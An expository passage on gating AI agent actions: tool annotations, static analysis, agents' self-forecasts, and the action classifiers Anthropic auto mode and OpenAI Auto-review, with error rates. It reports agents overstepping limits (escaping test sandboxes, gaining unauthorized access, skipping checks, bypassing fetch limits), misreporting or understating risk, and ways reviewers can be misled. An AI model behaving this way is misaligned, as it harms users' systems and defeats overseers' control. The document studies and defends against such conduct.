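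Opening the boundary for one purpose also weakens its limit on the possible consequences. An operator can allow connections to a single website, but can't tell from the destination whether the agent will read a page there or delete an account. The same is true of outside tools that act on other companies' systems. For these, Codex uses labels supplied with the tools.

### Labels on outside tools

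Many such tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. A server program offers tools, such as one that searches a calendar or deletes a file, and the agent's application, the client, decides whether to call them. Since March 2025, the protocol has let the server's developer attach annotations that describe how each tool behaves. The current draft schema, which follows the specification's July 2026 revision, still includes the four behavioral hints and defaults shown in the table.

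| Annotation | What it describes | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, rather than only adding something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

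Each default assumes the more dangerous answer, so a client that follows the specification treats a tool with no annotations as able to make destructive changes, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains on its blog that annotations are optional so that developers can publish servers easily. As a result, many servers have none, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

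A client might run a read-only tool immediately, show a warning before a destructive one, and retry an idempotent one after a network failure. But the developer of a malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol schema therefore calls all the annotations hints and says that clients should never use hints from untrusted servers to make decisions about tool use. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that could not be trusted.

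If a client wrongly treats a tool as destructive, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, whereas wrongly treating it as safe may lose the user's files. A client can therefore act on any server's claim that a tool is destructive, but accept claims that a tool is safe only from trusted servers. Codex follows the first half of this policy by always asking before it calls a tool with a destructive annotation, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

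Even an accurate annotation describes the tool, not the particular call. `delete_file` has the same annotation whether it is deleting a temporary file or a doctoral thesis. A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. Searching a user's email does little harm by itself, but the programmer Simon Willison has warned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content may get the agent to send out the private data. The protocol's developers have received five proposals for new annotations or related features, some of which would help clients notice such combinations. A working group is also considering whether to evaluate some annotations when a tool runs instead of declaring them in advance.

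### Analyzing a script before it runs

Static analysis, which works out without running a program what it may do, can give a more detailed forecast than a label or a pattern. Rice's theorem rules out a method that is always exact, but researchers can get useful results for restricted kinds of scripts.

Many software packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, for example, contain short shell scripts that run with full administrator rights when somebody installs, updates or removes the package. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues checked these scripts by symbolic execution in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (2020). Their tool works through a script with an unspecified file system in place of a real one. If a command creates the folder `/etc/example`, the tool follows the script separately for the case where the folder already exists and the case where it doesn't.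 It builds a logical description of how each path through the script changes the file system, and can then look for cases that violate Debian's rules for packages.

The tool analyzed a large share of Debian's roughly 28,000 scripts and led to reports of more than 150 violations. Developers had fixed over half of them by the time the paper appeared. This kind of analysis can find failures that occur only on computers with an unusual arrangement of files. Running the script on one test machine would probably miss them.

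The forecast depends on the analyst's description of each command a script calls. If the description of `mv`, which moves files, leaves out what happens when the destination already exists, the forecast will leave it out too. A clean result is also reliable only if the analysis covered every path through the script and no other program changes the same files during the run. Debian's scripts suit this approach because they are short and mostly rearrange files. Analyzing a script that sends a request to a payment service would also require a description of that service.

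### Proving what a cloud policy allows

Access policies for cloud services are easier to analyze because they are much simpler than programs. In Amazon's cloud, a policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain requests. A statement might allow employees to read files in one storage area, or deny all requests from outside the office network. If A₁ to Aₖ are the conditions of the allow statements and D₁ to Dₘ those of the deny statements, the policy grants a request r when:

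(A₁(r) or … or Aₖ(r)) and not (D₁(r) or … or Dₘ(r))

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates policies into formulas like this. Zelkova passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

Suppose an agent proposes replacing a storage area's policy. The gate can use the solver to search for a request that the new policy grants and the old one does not. If the solver finds one, such as a stranger reading a customer file, the gate has a concrete example of the new access. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the change gives nobody additional access. The proof covers every possible request, which testing could not do. If the solver runs out of time, the gate can refuse the change or refer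 it to a person.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always predict where a permission will spread when any sequence of commands might change the permissions. Zelkova's proofs are consistent with that result because Zelkova analyzes policies that stay fixed. If the new policy lets somebody edit the policy itself, Zelkova's proof holds only until they do so. The proof also assumes that the formulas match how Amazon's servers interpret policies, and that the analysis includes every policy that affects the request.

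Within those limits, the gate gets an exact forecast of who will be able to read a file. It also needs an estimate of the harm if they read it, but the policy doesn't specify whether the file contains a lunch menu or a list of patients.

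## The acting agent's own forecast

The main reason to ask the acting agent to forecast the consequences of its proposed action is that it may have information that a cloud policy or a static rule lacks. Its context, the text that its language model processes at each step, already contains the user's request, the agent's plan and the output of its earlier commands. This may include the contents of a file that it read ten steps earlier. An agent that has just listed the commits on every remote branch has the information needed to tell which one holds unmerged work.

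The agent's forecast can also cover several steps. If the plan is to read a customer list and then email it to a supplier, the agent can forecast the disclosure before it opens the file. Using the acting agent as the forecaster costs less in computing, because it only has to write a few more sentences, whereas another forecaster would have to gather the same facts again.

Anthropic already uses Claude's self-assessments to flag conversations that may involve harmful activity. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system that prompts Claude for this assessment just after it has responded. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But Claude makes these assessments after the response,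 so they don't show that an agent can predict what a command will do to a shared server.

### A conflict of interest

People who want an action to go ahead have a reason to describe it as harmless, and training can produce a similar bias in an agent. OpenAI has a separate agent review the actions that Codex would take outside its sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that optimizing the main agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

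The remote-branch example shows how this pressure could distort a forecast. Suppose the deletion has a 25% chance of destroying 40 hours of work, and the gate's limit is an expected loss of 8 hours. An honest forecast gives an expected loss of 10 hours, so the gate blocks the deletion. A forecast of 19% gives 7.6 hours, so the gate allows it. If the agent needs the deletion to finish its task and training rewards finished tasks, runs with the lower forecast will earn more reward. Training will then make low forecasts more common, even if nobody intended the agent to mislead the gate.

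An agent's explanation can bias other forecasters too, which is why Anthropic hides the agent's own prose from its action classifier.

### Honest mistakes and overeager actions

An agent without such a bias can still forecast badly. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, where the agent misunderstands how far an action's effects extend, from overeager behavior, where it understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve.

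In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to somebody else. If a gate had required a forecast, the agent would probably have predicted that the user's job would stop and nobody else would notice. If the job was somebody else's, the same mistake would make both the action and the forecast wrong.

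Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent picks the wrong job 2% of the time. Its own forecast will miss nearly all of these errors. If a second forecaster looks up each job's owner and overlooks one mismatch in ten, the wrong job would get through 0.2% of the time. The acting agent could do the same lookup, and a gate could require it to attach the result. This would help much more than asking the agent to think harder about the facts it already has.

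Overeager actions are different because the forecast may be correct. In another of Anthropic's cases, a deployment failed a check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped it. Improving the forecast would not have prevented this, because the agent could have predicted accurately that unchecked software would reach shared systems and still skipped the check, even though nobody had authorized it to.

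Some evidence suggests that models can recognize an overstep while committing it. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal workings indicated that it was aware that these actions were transgressive. A well-designed question might have prompted the model to warn about them. But recognizing that an action breaks a rule is easier than estimating how many hours of work it will destroy.

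Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes more serious incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* gives more details from Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing. The instructions indicated that the models had no internet access, but a testing partner's configuration error had left them connected. One early model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed somebody's personal information.

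Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A forecast that relied on the instructions would have predicted no harm outside the test, because breaking into a simulated company hurts nobody. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so one wrong premise could have made many forecasts wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe cases from later that year. Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. These actions look overeager, since an agent that works around a limit has presumably noticed it. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, which could have been an honest mistake or an overeager action.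 Anthropic gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems. It says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

### Recognizing a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured how often models avoid risks they can recognize. They used ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the results of tool calls, and collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. They turned each run into three tests:

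- The knowledge test describes the situation in general terms and asks whether the action is risky. One example is an agent that frees up disk space by deleting files without checking whether they are important.
- The identification test asks the same question about the full record of the run.
- The execution test gives the model the record up to the point just before the risky action and lets it choose what to do next.

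The nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. Their pass rates were 60% to 88% on the identification test and 5% to 26% on the execution test. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identification and execution.

The execution scores overstate the danger in ordinary use, because every run came from a situation where an agent had already acted badly, and a pass required the highest possible safety score. The first two tests contained only risky cases, so a model that called everything risky would have passed every case. But another part of the experiment suggests that the model's role matters. The researchers added a reviewer, using the same model as the agent, that read a general description of each proposed action, criticized it if it seemed risky and sent it back to the agent. The table shows pass rates on the execution test for four of the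 models.

| Model | Task instructions only | With safety instructions | With a reviewer using the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |

These models are now old, but *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller version of the problem in newer ones. The researchers gave 20 models the record of an unfinished task and had each model write its next thought and action. They also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original scenario and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one.

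In scenarios where the agent could do what the user asked without causing the harm in question, the leading models acted unsafely 5% to 7% of the time. When there was no safe way to do it, and the agent should have asked, warned, proposed something else or refused, they acted unsafely 27% to 40% of the time. General-purpose open-weight models outside the leading group did so 58% to 83% of the time. Language models judged safety, and their labels matched human ones in 79% of a sample of 84 cases, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large difference between the two kinds of scenario.

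Models generally acted more safely when their written reasoning treated something as a risk. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about half of the actions were unsafe even after it had spelled out the consequences. But unsafe actions most commonly occurred when the model's reasoning did not recognize any risk and it did what the user had asked. A gate that required a forecast before every action might therefore prevent some harm just by making the model consider the consequences.

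The models' behavior also depended on whether someone could check an action before it took effect. When the researchers removed that check, 45 of the 86 cases in which a model had acted safely became unsafe. In one case, models that had held back from sharing customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. Advance approval also changes what the agent is authorized to do, so this case does not test only its forecast of harm. It does show that an agent may become less careful when nobody else is checking, which is when the gate depends most on the agent's forecast.

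One possible cause is that agents learn to finish tasks rather than give them up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) proposes this explanation and tests whether it helps to give agents an explicit option to quit when a situation is risky or ambiguous.

### Confidence in its own success

A gate also needs an estimate of how reliable the agent's probabilities are. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether an agent can predict its own success at a task. An agent can succeed without being safe, for example by fixing a bug but deleting somebody's files along the way. But an agent that can't tell whether its own code works is unlikely to predict well what that code will do to other people's programs.

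In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of the same model then read each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded 35% of the time, but its average estimate was 73%. The figures were 22% and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5.

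Most of the errors were overestimates of the chance of success. Across all the methods tested, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. If forecasts of harm are overoptimistic in the same way, they will cause many more missed harms than false alarms.

Seeing the finished change did not seem to improve the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues scored the estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. Copies that saw only the task and the original code scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Copies that saw the finished change scored 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

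One explanation is that a plausible answer distracts the model from the problem's difficulty. In a task involving the web browser qutebrowser, the copy that had not seen a solution put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting. A copy that saw the finished code judged its logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the code failed.

Asking the copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the overconfidence. For one failed change to the Open Library website, the estimate fell from 85% to 25% because the copy found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. For Claude and Gemini, this instruction seemed to lower estimates more for failures than for successes. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, so a simple statistical correction worked better.

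A gate could apply such a correction itself. But if an agent's estimates barely distinguish good actions from bad ones, the corrected estimates will all be close to the average for that kind of action. The gate will then treat all actions of that kind alike, as a static rule does, while still requiring a forecast for each one.

Other experiments have found similar overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated it. In the robot experiments of *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed a task sometimes judged a failed attempt to be a success.

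### An accurate simulator that agents used badly

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better source of information would help. They let agents simulate an action before taking it. Nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families played two grid-based puzzle games, navigated to targets and controlled a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the actual environment, so its predictions were accurate. Each model did these tasks without the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to use it before acting.

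When the models could consult the simulator, the average success rate fell for six of the nine, rose slightly for two and did not change for one. GPT-4o fell from 40% to 36%, and GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48%. GPT-5 consulted the simulator in 21% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smallest Qwen model, did so in 7%. Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in almost every case, but its success rate still fell from 35% to 27%. Instructing the models to use the simulator lowered performance further.

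The failures came largely from how agents used the predictions. Some repeated the same simulation, kept changing their plans or misread the result. Agents that made more simulator calls tended to do worse, though harder problems may have caused both the extra calls and the failures.

The researchers also tested questions about images, using a video generator as the simulator. The models often used it to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible scene that matched it and strengthen the error. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and compare them with what it observes. For the canceled job, the agent would consider both that the job is the user's and that it is someone else's, then look for evidence of which is true.

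The study did not include Claude or Gemini models, and it measured task success rather than harm. It still shows that access to an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision. A gate can avoid part of this problem by running the simulation itself and deciding what to do with the result.

### Developers' tests of overstepping

Recent system cards report much better behavior, at least in tests. OpenAI built one test after several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

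OpenAI also simulated the use of Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as Sol. Astra never tried to get around Auto-review, the separate agent that checks Codex's requests, while Sol's rate was 5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, such as making unauthorized transactions or losing data.

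Later models have had similar results. The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news site, reports that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded the limits of its task in under 1% of cases in a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. That is a bad sign for self-forecasting, because a gate that relies on the agent's forecast works only if the agent reports the problems it knows about.

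Anthropic's results are less precise but suggest the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. But its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low after the incidents in its security tests.

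These tests measure what a model does, so a score of 0% doesn't show that the model can estimate harm. It may have learned to stay within explicit limits, which is valuable but won't help when it mistakes a shared database for a test copy. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

### Making the agent's forecast more useful

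A gate can treat the agent's warnings and reassurances differently, much as Codex does with labels on outside tools. If the agent predicts serious harm, the gate stops the action or asks a person. If it predicts no harm, the gate looks for other evidence. This uses what the agent has learned about the task without letting it approve its own actions. But if training penalizes the agent whenever a warning stops its work, it may learn to give fewer warnings.

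Developers can train agents to forecast their own success more accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each task several times and state its confidence at every step, then trained it by scoring each statement against the attempt's final outcome. On recorded runs of household tasks, text games and online shopping, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live training on the household tasks, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, without reducing task success.

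The method depends on a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports its true estimate. One example is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is q, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The expected penalty is smallest when p equals q, but it rises very little when p is slightly off. In the branch example, the true probability of harm is 0.25, and the gate would allow the deletion at a forecast of 0.19. Suppose the trainer runs every deletion on a copy, so that it can score the forecast even when the gate blocks the action. The false forecast raises the expected penalty by only 0.06², or 0.0036. If getting past the gate increases the agent's reward for finishing the task by more than that, training will favor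 the false forecast. A developer can remove this incentive by training the forecasts on tasks where they don't affect whether the agent may proceed.

Harm is also harder to score than success. A shopping task ends with the right purchase or the wrong one, but a lost branch may go unnoticed until a colleague returns from leave three weeks later.

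## A separate model that judges each action

An action classifier is a separate model that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. It has no role in completing the user's task, and unlike a static rule, it can consider what the user asked for. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex both work this way, and both companies have published error rates.

Auto mode's classifier outputs only a decision on whether to block the action, so the forecast and the gate's decision are a single judgment. It doesn't estimate a probability or how many hours somebody might lose. An operator can reword the classifier's instructions, but there is no numeric limit to lower from, say, 8 lost hours to 4.

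### How auto mode reaches a decision

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode handles each action in this order:

1. Static rules settle routine cases, such as file reads and ordinary edits inside the project.
2. Claude Code sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project.
3. In a fast stage, the classifier answers with a single token (a short unit of text), which means either "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to err toward blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
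4. If the fast stage blocks the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. This second answer is final.
5. If the answer is still to block, Claude Code tells the agent, which should look for a safer way to proceed and not try to get around the block.

Most actions pass the fast stage, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only when there is some doubt. The two stages differ only in their last instruction, so the server can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

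The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its effects rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate what the script does. It should treat several commands joined on one line as a single action. The instructions also list actions to block and exceptions, and include a rule that anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it. Under this rule, the deletion of remote branches described earlier is unauthorized.

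A refusal rarely ends the session. The agent usually finds another approach, so a false alarm adds about one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, it shut down unattended agents that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. In most sessions, the agent receives a fixed notice that the classifier blocked the action, with no explanation.

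### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls, such as file contents, web pages and command output.

Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's prose, the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved an action earlier. But some of the user's messages make little sense without that prose. If the agent asks in prose whether it may delete a server and the user replies "yes", the classifier sees the reply without the question.

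Removing tool results protects the classifier from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. Anthropic argues that the classifier seldom needs these results. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website, the classifier can block the action without knowing where the instruction came from. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

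But tool results also contain most of what the agent has learned about the state of the system. Without them, the classifier can't tell whether the agent in the "cancel my job" example got the job's number from a search or made it up. In the branch example, the classifier doesn't receive the list of commits. The acting agent has this kind of information, which is a reason to use its own forecast.

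One of auto mode's rules deals with this gap by blocking the action. If the agent proposes `rm -rf "$DIR"` and the folder's name came from an earlier command's output, Anthropic has the classifier refuse the deletion until the agent writes out the full path.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore reduce false alarms, but they also give the classifier statements it can mistake for permission.

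### Errors at each stage

Anthropic measured false alarms on real tool calls by its employees, and missed harm on two smaller sets of harmful actions.

| Test set | Type of error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed harm | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed harm | 1.8% | 5.7% |

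The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage has blocked, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the fast stage missed. If the fast stage misses a share m of harmful actions, and the reasoning stage then releases a share r of the ones it blocked, the total share of missed harm is:

m + (1 − m)r

For the overeager actions, m is 6.6% and the total is 17%, so r is about 11%, which means the reasoning stage released about one in nine of those the fast stage had blocked. The same calculation gives about 4% for the data leaks. The reasoning stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast stage had blocked, so it clearly, though imperfectly, distinguishes them from the overeager ones.

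The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody later flagged, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backward for users who carefully review every action.

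### Danger and consent

In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a branch's history on the server), but had wrongly concluded that the user consented to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push that the user had never mentioned. It could also treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

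To judge danger, the model has to predict what an action will do, and it also has to judge whether the user consented to that. Even with a complete list of the commits that the force-push will erase, it could still misjudge whether "clean up the PR" gave permission to erase them, so better predictions alone would not fix most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

The forecast still matters for consent, because people approve an action at a certain scale. Someone who approves deleting three old branches hasn't approved deleting thirty. Anthropic found that the classifier tends to stop once it finds something that looks like approval, without checking whether the approval covers the whole action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

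The classifier sometimes makes this comparison correctly. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected that the role granted far more access than the user had requested.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes explicit rules about consent for auditing what agents have done. A user who says "go ahead" or "do it" authorizes what the agent has just proposed, from that point on. A question doesn't authorize anything, however enthusiastic it is, and neither does silence, an earlier approval for different work, or the agent's belief that the user clearly wanted the change. But to apply the rule about "go ahead", an auditor needs to know what the agent had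 just proposed, and auto mode's classifier can't read a proposal that the agent made in prose.

Delegation can also make it hard to tell whether the user consented to a task. Claude Code can start subagents, which receive the main agent's instructions in place of a user's message. A classifier that monitored only the subagent would treat every delegated task as a user request. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

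Users can also state limits in the conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortening removes the user's message, the restriction is lost. Anthropic recommends a static deny rule for anything that must never happen.

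### OpenAI's Auto-review

Far fewer actions reach the reviewer in Codex, because most stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, including requests to open a new website in the browser. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas in manual mode it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

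The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the request under review, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does.

Auto-review could therefore check who owns a job before the agent cancels it, which auto mode's classifier can't determine from the transcript it receives. The tradeoff is that text written by the agent or an attacker can influence the reviewer. The companies tested their systems on different actions, so their results don't show which inputs work better.

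When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction from Codex not to pursue the same outcome by other means. Three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

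To measure false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer requests that users had approved in real internal sessions, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% are not necessarily false alarms, because the researchers point out that users often approve prompts without understanding them. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.

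OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate is hard to compare with auto mode's 17%, because the 17% comes from real actions and the 9.7% comes from invented cases, which may be easier to recognize. OpenAI used invented cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee, and its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues note that a model that deliberately hid its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. Mistakes inside the workspace, such as overwriting uncommitted edits, also go unreviewed.

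### People as the baseline

Whether a miss rate of 17% or 9.7% is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces, which is usually a person answering permission prompts. To find out how well people do this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to prompts.

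The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts imply the following overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person who reviewed only the commands that auto mode had allowed would have added little, since the testers stopped only six of those 116 commands, or about 5%. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

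The study probably understates how well people can catch dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a deletion and knew less about which files mattered. The planted commands also suited the classifier because they were clearly dangerous and presumably unrelated to anything the tester had asked for. The study therefore mostly tested whether the testers and the classifier could recognize danger. It was a weaker test of how they handle questions of consent, which caused most of the classifier errors that were examined. Anthropic also reported only how often each stopped the planted command, not how often it refused a harmless one.

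People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes the whole task, and users can compare it with what they wanted. This suggests that people are more useful for deciding what an agent should do than for checking each command. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

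Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

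For many users, the realistic alternative is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, according to the same article. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these comparisons and used them to justify a change to its product. On August 14, 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to a later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default for all interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code from version 2.1.283. Administrators can turn the mode off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Codex, Auto-review is an optional setting.

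### Supplying the missing facts

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the information it lost with the tool results. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether any exists. The classifier can now distinguish a folder where the command would destroy a day of edits from one where it would destroy nothing.

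It also gets information on whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. Pushing a company's code to the team's private repository is routine, while pushing it to a public one leaks it.

Claude Code collects these facts itself, so they don't depend on what the agent reports or require the classifier to read whole files and web pages. An operator can add other facts by attaching a note to a tool's result, and Anthropic passes the note to the classifier. For example, a company could write a small program that looks up the owner of each computing job. The classifier now also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file where users keep standing instructions for a project.

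Some of these changes followed pilot tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK. According to the company's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), its researchers inserted harmful actions of varying severity into records of real sessions, ran existing monitoring benchmarks, and staged live attacks on the classifier. They gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and held back another for later.

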